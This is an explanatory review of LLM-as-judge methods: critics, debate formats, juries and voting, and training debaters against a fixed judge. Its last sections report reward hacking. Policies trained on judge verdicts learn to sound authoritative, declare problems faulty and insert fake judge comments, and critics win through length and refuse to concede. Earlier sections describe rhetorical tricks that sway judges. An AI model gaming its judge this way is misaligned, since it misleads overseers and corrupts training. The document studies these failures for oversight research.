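A judge that always copied its critic would be exactly as accurate as the critic, so copying would pay whenever the critic was the more accurate of the two. Real judges follow the critic only some of the time. Let *p* be the share of answers the critic assesses correctly, *R* the judge's accuracy when the critic is right, and *W* its accuracy when the critic is wrong. With the critic's help, the judge's accuracy is:

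accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × W

If the judge is right on a share *s* of answers when it reads alone, the critic helps only if:

p > (s − W) / (R − W)

The June post by Elasky and colleagues gives *R* and *W* for three pairs, calling them recall. Treating them as accuracies and combining them with the error rates on code gives these thresholds:

| Pair | Judge right when critic is right (R) | Judge right when critic is wrong (W) | Judge right alone, on code (s) | Critic must be right | Critic was right, on code |
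|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 90.3% | 56.4% | 83.3% | 79% | 80% |
| Large Qwen | 87.5% | 46.6% | 78.3% | 78% | 89% |
| Small Qwen | 77.5% | 52.2% | 74.9% | 90% | 76% |

The gpt-oss critic barely reached its threshold and its judge gained nothing, while large Qwen's critic was well above its threshold and its judge gained a lot. For small Qwen, the formula predicts a loss of about 3 points, but the judge's accuracy on code rose from 74.9% to 77.6%. The thresholds are rough because the post does not specify which tasks *R* and *W* cover, and they probably include some maths.

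The team thinks its judges may largely be accepting the critic's verdict without checking it, because their recall drops by 25 to 41 points when the critic is wrong. Some of that drop would occur without any deference, since critics tend to be wrong about hard questions, which the judges would often get wrong by themselves. Comparing the judges' verdicts on those same questions with and without the critic would show how much of the drop comes from deference.

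In the May tests, critics approved wrong answers in 7% to 20% of all cases. They objected to right answers in 1% to 2% of logic puzzles and in 3% to 11% of code problems, where they often traced the program incorrectly. A judge that cannot run the code has trouble spotting a false trace, but it can check a false claim about a grid against the examples.

### Why rebuttals changed little

Removing every speech after the critic's opening left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the three successful May pairs. A critic that has found a flaw describes it in its opening, so a judge willing to check can do so without the later speeches, which rarely contain a new test. On one logic puzzle, for example, the critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7, then repeated the mistake after the proposer quoted the row again correctly.

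Rebuttals influenced the weakest judge, small Qwen, more than the stronger judges, but did not make it more accurate. On code, they moved 104 of its verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 the other way, but the number of mistakes barely changed. On maths, they lowered its macro-F1 from 0.625 to 0.575.

Full debates also cost the most. For large Qwen on code, judging an existing answer cost about 1.6 cents, judging it with the critic's opening cost 2.1 cents, and a full debate cost 5.9 cents. For labelling answers, Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend one answer, one critique and one verdict, after testing on a small labelled sample whether the critic beats the judge. They make no such recommendation for training, where Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that an extra round can help a weaker judge.

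### A critic that may not concede

Elasky and colleagues defend letting the critic agree as the fairest match for open consultancy, despite the objection that such a critic only assists the judge. For training, they propose a partly competitive reward. When the two models disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, neither gains, and both lose if the answer is wrong. They have not yet tested whether this reward keeps a critic honest.

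In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested an adversarial critic that had to attack every answer, including the right ones. This appears to be the study that Kenton and colleagues cite as Gould and colleagues. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about 500 dollars. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, as a cheap imitation of training. They measured how often the selected answer was correct, not how often the judge's verdicts were.

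Without a critic, selecting answers more strongly for the judge's approval lowered accuracy on coding problems but raised it by about 20 points on grid puzzles. Adding one ordinary critique countered the decline on coding problems and also helped with formal proofs. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference. In one respect this matches the results of Elasky and colleagues, where most of the benefit also came from having a critique at all.

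The two studies differ on rebuttals. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, a rebuttal improved accuracy on coding problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. A likely reason the studies differ is that Arcadia's critics were forbidden to concede, so they had to invent objections to right answers, which gave the proposer something worth rebutting. These critics also could not reason privately, so they often raised several false objections before reaching a real one.

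A critique can succeed with very little checking, as one of the study's examples shows. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree. For a centre with two leaves, the formula gives 6. One critic also calculated 6, called the match accidental and left the judge 59% sure that the program was right. Another calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct figure is 5, one step to reach the first leaf and an average of four more to reach the second. The second critique led the judge to reject a formula that was wrong, even though the critic's own figure was also wrong, and the judge gave its verdict in a single word.

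The study used only 28 questions in its main tests, too few to rule out a small benefit from stronger critics. A follow-up analysis suggests it is better to average the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques, which improved the selection considerably, than to pick the harshest one, which helped noticeably only on coding problems with rebuttals.

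## Do judges do better by arguing with one another or by voting?

Judges that vote independently usually do at least as well as judges that argue with one another, and they use less computation. Much of the apparent benefit of discussion comes from collecting several verdicts instead of one. Discussion helps more when the participants have different information, and possibly when the question is a matter of taste. The evidence comes mostly from small models, and in the best-controlled tests the models answer questions instead of grading answers.

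### From one judge to a courtroom

ChatEval, which Chi-Min Chan and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the single judge with a group of models that discuss an answer before scoring it. Each model has a persona, so one might concentrate on facts and another on style. According to Yu, this improved the correlation with human scores on open-ended questions and dialogue by roughly 10 to 16% over a single model. *MAD-Fact* (2025) applies the idea to long answers. It splits an answer into factual claims, has a jury of models discuss each one, and takes a majority vote. The last speaker breaks ties because it has seen the whole discussion.

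Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, built something closer to a courtroom. To compare two answers, D3 goes through four steps, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role:

1. Advocates defend each answer, whatever its merits. Their prompt asks for a "fierce defense" of at most 100 words and encourages rhetoric.
2. A judge scores each side's defence from 1 to 20 on six criteria, including accuracy, clarity and how well it answers the other side.
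3. Five jurors read the question, the answers, the arguments and the judge's scores. They have the personas of a retired ethics professor, an environmental activist, a business owner, a social worker and a technology entrepreneur. Each juror scores both answers alone.
4. The majority of the jurors decides, and the judge's total breaks any tie.

In D3, a panel of jurors votes on a debate with assigned sides, without discussing it with one another. Their votes aren't entirely independent, because every juror sees the judge's scores first.

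D3 has two versions. In MORE, three advocates per answer write at the same time, and a model merges their arguments into one defence, which is judged in a single round. In SAMRE, one advocate per answer argues for up to five rounds, revising its case after reading the judge's feedback and the opponent's last speech. The debate stops early if the judge's scores settle or the budget runs out. Debates lasted 2.71 rounds on average, and continuing after the scores had settled changed only 6% of verdicts.

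The table shows how often each system agreed with people on MT-Bench. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes, and they largely determine the cost.

| System | Agreement with people | Kappa | Tokens per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 72.5% | 0.45 | 850 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 0.52 | 2,800 |
| D3, MORE version | 85.1% | 0.58 | 3,050 |
| D3, SAMRE version | 86.3% | 0.60 | 4,650 |

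By these figures, MORE uses 3.6 times as many tokens as one judge and SAMRE 5.5 times as many, although the text of the paper gives 4.65 for SAMRE. The reported totals probably leave out much of the reading, so the true ones are likely higher. Each juror has to read everything a single judge reads, plus the debate, and five times the single judge's 850 tokens is already 4,250.

The gain also depends on the model. With Llama-3-70B as the evaluator, a single judge agreed with people 68.3% of the time, ChatEval 73.1% and D3's MORE method 73.9%. D3's lead over ChatEval shrank from 6.9 points to 0.8.

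Giving each side several advocates and counting only its best defence does not always widen the gap between the scores of a better and a worse answer, although Harrasse and colleagues offer a proof that it does. Suppose defences of the better answer score anywhere from 50 to 100, and defences of the worse one anywhere from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. With one advocate each, the average scores are 75 and 50. With three each, the best scores average 87.5 and 75. The gap falls from 25 points to 12.5 because, with more attempts, even the worse answer is likely to get a good defence.

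### Where D3's gain comes from

To find out which parts of D3 matter, Harrasse and colleagues varied the number of jurors and removed their personas.

| Jurors | Agreement with people | Swap consistency | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, no persona | 72.5% | 81.7% | 0.45 |
| One, with a persona | 74.8% | 83.2% | 0.47 |
| Five, no personas | 81.3% | 90.1% | 0.54 |
| Five, with personas | 85.1% | 94.8% | 0.58 |

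The paper does not specify whether the lone juror read the debate. The juror's accuracy and kappa are identical to those of the ordinary single judge, which did not read it. If the lone juror did, the arguments did not improve a single judge's results, and the whole gain came from the extra jurors and personas. If it did not, the top row repeats the ordinary baseline, and the step to five jurors adds a debate and four more votes at once.

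Another of their figures makes me think the lone juror did not read it. Any two of the five persona jurors agreed on 89.5% of their votes, which limits how much a majority vote can help. In the best case, every disagreement is a 3–2 split in which the majority is right. Six of the ten possible pairs of jurors disagree in such a split, so at most 0.105 / 0.6 = 17.5% of questions could split that way. On those questions, the majority scores 100% and the average juror 60%:

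largest possible gain from voting = 0.175 × 0.4 = 0.07

Voting could therefore raise a persona juror's 74.8% to at most 81.8%, but the five jurors together reached 85.1%. The debate is the most likely reason for the rest of the gain, unless the agreement figure comes from different questions.

Even so, the ablation does not measure what the debate contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with five persona jurors who vote on the two answers without reading any arguments. If five judges were each right 72.5% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right 86.8% of the time, more often than either version of D3. Five copies of one model share many mistakes, so they will fall well short of that, but only an experiment can show by how much.

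### Panels that share their mistakes

In *SLMJury*, which tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, voting and discussion each barely improved judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The researchers tested all ten possible panels of three from their five best judges, and the best panel was right 89.61% of the time.

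They explain this with a formula for the variance of a panel's error. If K judges each have an error rate ε, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

variance = ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

If three judges' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging their votes cuts the variance to a third of one judge's. If the errors are strongly correlated (ρ = 0.9), the variance is still 93% of one judge's, so the extra votes help very little. The best judges mostly failed on the same answers, and choosing judges from different model families does not always solve this problem.

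Discussion lowered accuracy. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 0.77 points lower together than the same model judging alone, and three copies of Phi-4-mini scored 0.69 points lower. The best team of different models finished 3.29 points below its strongest member, but a plain vote among the same three models might also have fallen short of that member, so the teams of identical models are the fairer test.

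The researchers suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives judges little to discuss, so a confident judge can talk a correct one into a mistake. Their judges also had the reference answer, which left even less for another judge to add. In the bookshop example, a judge that has the correct total of 280 can reject 295 without help.

### A critic that makes the judge less steady

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two roles from ChatEval, a judge and a critic. The judge scores two answers, the critic responds to the verdict with a prompt that encourages it to disagree, and the judge keeps or revises the verdict, for three rounds. The researchers then repeated the process with one edit, such as swapping the answers, and measured how many verdicts stayed the same.

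The table shows swap consistency on 480 pairs from MT-Bench. The judge is always R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, which scored 0.772 with no critic.

| Critic | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| Another copy of the judge | 0.696 | 0.702 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.621 | 0.642 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.594 | 0.617 |

The other edits were padding one answer, claiming that most people preferred one of the answers, and telling the judge to solve the problem first. One round of criticism lowered consistency under every edit, in all nine pairings of judge and critic and on both benchmarks. Further rounds restored little of the lost consistency.

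Ma and colleagues call this an amplification of bias, but lower consistency is not the same as lower accuracy. When a judge gives different verdicts in the two orders, at most one of them can be right, so consistency only sets a ceiling:

average accuracy ≤ (1 + consistency) / 2

Accuracy can be at most 88.6% when consistency is 0.772, and at most 79.7% when it is 0.594. Under either limit, a judge that was right 65% of the time before the critic was added could be right 60% or 75% of the time afterwards. One of the two benchmarks has human labels that would allow a direct test of accuracy, but the published comparison covers only consistency.

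The drop also reflects more than bias. A discussion involves several generated texts, any of which might differ on a second run, and a critic encouraged to disagree gives the judge a new reason to change its verdict each time. Repeating the discussion without any edit, as Lukassen and colleagues did for single judges, would show how much of the drop is noise. A judge that changes its verdict after solving the problem may also be correcting itself, since step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy in most of Soumik's tests.

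The choice of critic matters a great deal. Ma and colleagues also tried a critic modified to be unaffected by the order of the answers. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's swap consistency on MT-Bench rose from 0.793 to 0.831 after three rounds, whereas it had fallen to 0.648 with an ordinary copy of the model as critic.

Reading other judges' verdicts without arguing did less harm. When GPT-4o-mini read four independent judgements before giving its own, its swap consistency on the second benchmark rose from 0.793 to 0.854. D3's verdicts also became steadier with more jurors, as one would expect, because a few jurors can change their minds without changing the majority.

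### Talking or sampling more?

A group that discusses a question produces many answers, so a fair test compares it with a vote among the same number of independent answers. Researchers have mostly run this test on question answering, using a method called multi-agent debate. Each model answers, reads the others' answers and revises its own, and the group votes at the end. A judge that marks an answer right or wrong also gives a short answer, so the results probably apply to judges, but judges may have more to discuss when grading an essay than an arithmetic problem.

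In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared voting with discussion among five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. The vote counted only the five initial answers, so the discussions used more computation than the vote.

| Model | One answer | Best discussion format | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Qwen's discussion did worse than its vote overall only because of arithmetic, where the discussion was right 76% of the time and the vote 99%. Across the other six benchmarks, Qwen's discussion was level with the vote, at 73.4% against 73.2%, while Llama's was still about two points behind.

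One of the seven benchmarks tests judging by having models pick which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Llama scored 54.0% with discussion and 49.7% by voting. Both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so this is weak evidence that discussion helps judges.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared discussion with voting, using nine answers per question for each method. Either three copies of a model discussed the question for three rounds, or the same model answered it nine times independently and the majority answer was used. The averages below cover 23 open-weight models.

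| Task | One answer | Discussion | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

The first two columns of figures show gains of 3 to 7 points with discussion on the last three tasks, but voting achieved the same gains without any discussion and did significantly better on common sense. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but the discussions took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because every model had to reread the other models' answers in each round.

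Long transcripts also caused an error that other studies may have missed. Some discussions ran to more text than the models could take in, so the models returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one comparison, discussion at first appeared to trail voting by 1.8 points, but the gap fell to 0.06 points when Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected tests with room for more text.

Part of the benefit of discussion may come just from the chance to revise. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), ten copies of a model either read one another's reasoning or reconsidered their answers alone, then voted. On hard maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8% with discussion and 61.0% with solitary revision. It did best, at 63.2%, when each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems. Discussion did not beat solitary revision in any of six tests, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times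 as many tokens.

The copies also converged on popular answers, whether or not those answers were right. On hard academic questions, Qwen's answers matched the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. At least one of the ten copies had the right answer to 74.3% of these questions, but the group chose it on only 60.7%. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, which no voting rule could be expected to pick out.

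Adding voters seems more worthwhile than adding rounds of discussion. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy rose slightly with more participants and fell slightly with more rounds before the vote. After discussion, voting did better than requiring agreement on reasoning tasks and slightly worse on factual ones, so the best way to end a discussion may depend on the task.

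### Why talking can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a *martingale*. This is a quantity, such as a gambler's money in a fair game, that may rise or fall at each step but whose expected next value equals its present value.

In their theory, a model's belief works like an urn of balls, each marked with an answer. Suppose five models working on the bookshop problem each start with six balls for 280, the correct answer, and four for 295. Each model draws a ball at random and gives that answer, so it has a 60% chance of being right. Each then adds a matching ball to its urn for each of the five answers, including its own.

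On average, three of the five answers are right, so the urn goes from six correct balls out of ten to nine out of fifteen, which is still 60%. The share rises to 67% if four answers are right and falls to 53% if only two are. Gains and losses cancel out on average, so the discussion makes no model more likely to be right.

Voting does help, because the right answer needs only a majority:

0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.683

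A vote on five models' initial answers is right 68.3% of the time. If the models vote after one round of discussion instead, accuracy falls slightly, to 67.5%. By then they have all read the same answers, so any misleading answers affect all five at once.

The proof assumes that models count answers and ignore the reasons for them. A model that reads "100 + 90 + 90 = 280", checks the sum and drops 295 does not behave like the urn, because the right answer influences it more than the wrong one. The theorem shows that discussion is useless if models only count answers, but experiments have to determine whether real discussions work that way.

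The experiments suggest that discussion improves individual models' accuracy only a little. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the average accuracy of individual models stayed roughly flat from round to round. Ferreira and colleagues found that discussion corrected a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 4.0%, so good reasons had some effect. Almost all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% when the models read one another's answers once, and then stayed level through five rounds.

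Choi and colleagues also tried to steer debate towards correct answers. When they used the answer key to stop any model from abandoning a right answer, Qwen's average rose to as much as 83.6%. Their best method without the key, having models favour the previous round's majority answer, raised the average to 76.3%, still just below the plain vote.

### When an exchange can add something

Ferreira and colleagues tested 80 teams of three different models, which make somewhat different mistakes and so should have more to learn from one another. The teams scored 88.4% after discussion and 89.4% when the same models answered independently and voted. Mixing models helped weak teams a great deal, but voting provided at least as much of that benefit as discussion. In teams of five drawn from four different models, discussion and voting performed equally well.

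Judges have a better reason to talk when they have different information. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), a fact-checking system, one model uses retrieved documents and another uses web search results. For a claim about the first ascent of Obispo, the initial verdict was insufficient evidence, but after further rounds the verdict changed to supported. An immediate vote would have kept the initial verdict. The urn theory does not cover this case, because the models are learning facts as well as opinions. Discussion helps for the same reason in experiments where debaters quote a text that the judge cannot see.

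Debate may also be worthwhile when an initial vote produces no winner. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared a vote of three with a two-model debate on questions that require combining several facts, limiting each method to 960 generated tokens per question. When all three of Llama-3.1-8B's votes differed, debate corrected 16 answers and spoiled 2. When at least two votes agreed, it corrected 31 and spoiled 35. Ministral showed a similar but weaker pattern.

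Debating only when all three votes differed scored 1.3 points higher than the best single method for Llama and 1.7 points higher for Ministral, but both gains could be due to chance. This rule also misses most of the questions on which debate would help. Of the 47 wrong votes that debate corrected for Llama, 17 had been unanimous and 14 had split two to one. Hu and colleagues report the unanimous share as 66%, but by their own counts it is 36%, and it is 66% only if the two-to-one votes are included.

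Discussion beat voting in at least one test where both used the same number of model calls. In *MADIAVE* (2025), models infer product attributes that a listing does not state. Two GPT-4o agents reached 87.9% accuracy after five rounds of discussion, compared with 86.7% for a vote of ten independent answers. The advantage was largest for household products, where the clues were harder to read.

Harrasse and colleagues report that personas raised D3's agreement with people by 5.7 points on tasks that involve taste, such as writing, ethics and role play, but by only 0.5 on coding, maths and factual questions. With personas, agreement was about 81% on both groups of tasks, below the 85.1% reported for the whole benchmark, so these scores must come from a different selection of questions. Random sets of five personas worked almost as well as the chosen set, so variety seems to matter more than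 any particular persona.

Personas can lower accuracy on questions with a right answer. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, they usually made small models less accurate, and near-identical personas lowered accuracy the most. In *SLMJury*, an instruction to be lenient cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, though it barely affected the strongest judges.

D3's jurors vote without discussion, so its results support using varied panels but don't show whether discussion helps. ChatEval's referees do talk to one another, but the 10 to 16% improvement is over a single model, and the same personas might have done as well by voting without discussion.

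## Do debaters learn to exploit the judge?

Training debaters to win teaches them both to argue better and to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer during training with a trained critic than without one, but only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. Even when debaters are untrained, factors unrelated to the truth, such as who speaks first and how an argument sounds, can sway the judge.

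### Who speaks first

In a *sequential* debate, the second debater reads the first one's speech before replying and has the last word. In a *simultaneous* debate, both write their speeches for a round at the same time and see each other's only afterwards.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that the second debater usually had the advantage in sequential debates. Each of six pairs of models debated moral and other contested questions 290 times before the same judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. If order had no effect, the second debater would win about 145 of these debates, and rarely more than 162. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won far more often than chance can explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a one-sided pairing in which o3 won 76% of the debates.

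Speaking order may not fully explain the second debater's advantage. The first debater chose its side after reading a description of an imaginary judge who disagreed with the debater's own view. Models often switched sides to please this judge, which left the second debater defending the view the first had abandoned. But Claude judged without that persona, so where Claude and both debaters had leaned the same way beforehand, the second debater had the easier side. Reversing the speaking order does not solve this, because the new first debater makes the same kind of choice.

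Simultaneous debate allows a cleaner test of whether the order of speeches sways the judge. Neither speech in a round answers the other, so researchers can show the judge the same debate twice, with the speeches in opposite orders. In a sequential debate, the swap would put a reply before the speech it answers. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous speeches for this reason in their 2026 experiment, and found that the small judges mostly favoured the debater whose speech came first. As with single answers, swapping the order means that, over many debates, neither side benefits from it.

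### Rhetoric that sways people

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can sway human judges even when an opponent has the chance to reply. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had blamed most. The judges read only the debate, in which each side described the case, made its argument and answered the other. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways:

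- *Anchoring* rearranged the points so that an early one would colour the rest.
- *Fallacies* introduced faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- *Jargon* replaced plain words with technical or legal language.
- *Length* added words and one more supporting reason.

Each story had one unaltered debate and 16 altered ones, two versions for each combination of four methods and two sides, for a total of 68 debates. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, and those who were right received a small bonus.

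The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. This figure is half the difference between two shares. People chose the first speaker 67% of the time when the first speaker's side had the altered speeches, and 50% of the time when the second speaker's side had them:

shift = (0.67 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.085

The small difference from 8.6 points comes from rounding.

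| Method | Shift towards the altered side, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No method had a significant effect by itself. The plan assigned only 80 judges to each method, so the experiment could easily have missed real differences between them.

Liu and colleagues had also selected the altered debates for their power to sway. They kept a debate only if at least one of the six language models judging it moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. But the selection also makes the experiment a mild imitation of training, in which arguments are tried on a model thousands of times and the ones that work are kept. The arguments selected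 for swaying models also swayed people.

Only one side used the rhetoric in each altered debate, and the effects might have cancelled out if both had. The longer speeches also gave judges an extra reason to consider, so a person they persuaded had not necessarily made a mistake.

Recognising the rhetoric may offer some protection. Only 30% of people correctly identified the altered side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, so some may have suspected that side because they had already rejected it.

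Human judges also seemed to favour the first speaker. They were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the speaking order was the same in every version of a story, so this compares two stories with two others, and the pair in which that debater spoke second may just have been harder.

### Why training is a harder test

When the judge's verdict is the reward, the *policy*, as researchers call the model in training, earns as much by winning through the judge's mistake as by being right. Suppose a policy solves 60% of its maths problems, and the judge approves 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The average reward is:

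0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

If the policy improves at maths until it solves 70% of problems, the reward rises to 0.72. If it instead learns a writing style that gets 80% of its wrong answers approved, the reward rises to 0.86 without any improvement at maths, and the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key falls from 0.62 to 0.14. A developer with no answer key would see only the rising reward. Researchers call raising the reward without improving at the task *reward hacking*, and judge hacking is one form of it.

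Unlike a mathematical technique, a persuasive manner can also work on almost any question. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues found that policies rewarded by an answer key received much more reward on the problems they had practised than on new ones. The gap was much smaller for policies rewarded by a judge. They infer that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them.

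This is also why best-of-N selection, which Arcadia Alignment used as a low-compute substitute for training, is a less demanding test. It picks among answers that an untrained model already writes, one question at a time. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that the method cannot reveal habits that help debaters win across many questions, which real training might reinforce.

### Early attempts to train debaters

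The first attempts to train debaters used questions about stories that the judge could not read. Ansh Radhakrishnan reported in 2023 that training had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. NYU's Alignment Research Group then found that judges became more accurate as debaters improved, but accuracy also rose in comparison conditions without a real opponent.

In the finished 2024 version of that work, Arnesen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate against copies of itself. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from each. Training then favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had fine-tuned on people's verdicts because the ordinary version sided with consultants 72% of the time.

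Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although they were not rewarded for its accuracy. Training a consultant in a similar way did not raise accuracy. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' skills also worked on a different judge. Their win rates with the trained judge and with an ordinary GPT-4o correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, which had apparently learned what persuaded one particular judge.

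Rebuttal contributed little, however. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy, averaging over different stages of training:

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, in separate readings that the researchers averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one consultant. Seven of those points came from hearing both sides argue without seeing each other's speeches. Verdicts were just as accurate when debates had a single round, which leaves no room for rebuttal.

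The researchers also assigned these debaters the answers they had to defend, so the experiment could show whether training improves verdicts but not whether it teaches a model to answer correctly.

### A proposer, a critic and a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate training improves the answers themselves. The RLAIF in their title stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which usually means training on a model judge's verdicts. They trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both proposer and critic on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems alone. The model being trained began slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

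Each debate consisted of one solution and one short critique. Both players reasoned privately before writing, and the judge made eight independent judgments of whether the final answer was right.

The proposer's reward, r, was the share of the eight verdicts in favor of the answer, and the critic's was 1 − r. If six verdicts were in favor, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Neither reward depended on the answer key, which the researchers used only for measurement.

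In one comparison, the proposer was trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the verdicts correlated steadily less with the answer key. The proposer had learned to sound authoritative, to declare problems faulty, and to add comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

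With the critic, the correlation stayed stable much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty, but it did not develop the same ways of fooling the judge.

### What "45% of the gap" means

Kenton and colleagues also trained the proposer directly on the answer key, as an approximate upper limit. These are the best accuracies each method reached on problems outside the training set:

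| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.7263 |
| Judge with a critic | 0.7474 |
| Answer key | 0.7730 |

The share of the gap that debate recovered is its gain over the judge alone, divided by the answer key's gain over the judge alone:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 = 0.45

In absolute terms, debate added 2.1 percentage points. The share is sensitive to small errors because it divides one small difference by another. If debate's true peak were 0.7369, the lower end of its interval, the share would be 23%. If the answer key's true peak were 0.7585, the lower end of its interval, the share would be 66%.

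The researchers combined three runs without a critic and four with a critic, and had only one run with the answer key. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent, although the answers to a hard problem tend to all be wrong.

They reasonably consider stability more important than the higher peak, because finding the peak requires an answer key. A developer without one would not know when to stop training, and without the critic, further training could make the model worse while its reward improved.

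Some of the stability may come from slower learning, however. Kenton and colleagues cut each update to a quarter of the size in the debate runs to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A policy that changes more slowly will take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. Training a proposer without a critic at the same slow pace would show how much of the benefit comes from the critic.

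Simpler remedies failed. The proposer learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it assessed one. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made its later decline steeper. In early trials, training with a critic that did not learn worked no better than training without one.

That last result seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic works about as well as an optimised one. The difference may come from how long the proposer has to adapt. A proposer that trains for thousands of steps against a fixed critic can learn what that critic misses, whereas best-of-N selection only picks one of a few answers.

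### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs without a word limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for length. Its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem. In their online account, Kenton and colleagues add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. This makes sense, because if the judge rejects everything, right and wrong answers earn the same reward and the proposer has nothing to learn from.

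The researchers therefore capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized any that ran over. All three limits worked about equally well. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models unless something restricts the players. Word limits can keep a critic from overwhelming the judge, but they may also leave it too little room to explain a subtle error.

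The limit did not make the critic honest. The critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because it received no reward when the judge approved an answer. A second version of the instructions, which told the critic to argue against every solution, led to the same behaviour. Under both versions, the critic sometimes exposed steps that the proposer had skipped, and sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem or relied on emphatic language. The shift away from conceding casts doubt on the cooperative critic that Elasky and colleagues used, at least under a reward of 1 − r.

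Even when the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, training with the reward brought it to about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with normal instructions. They call this a mild test, since an instruction is easier to unlearn than a habit from earlier training.

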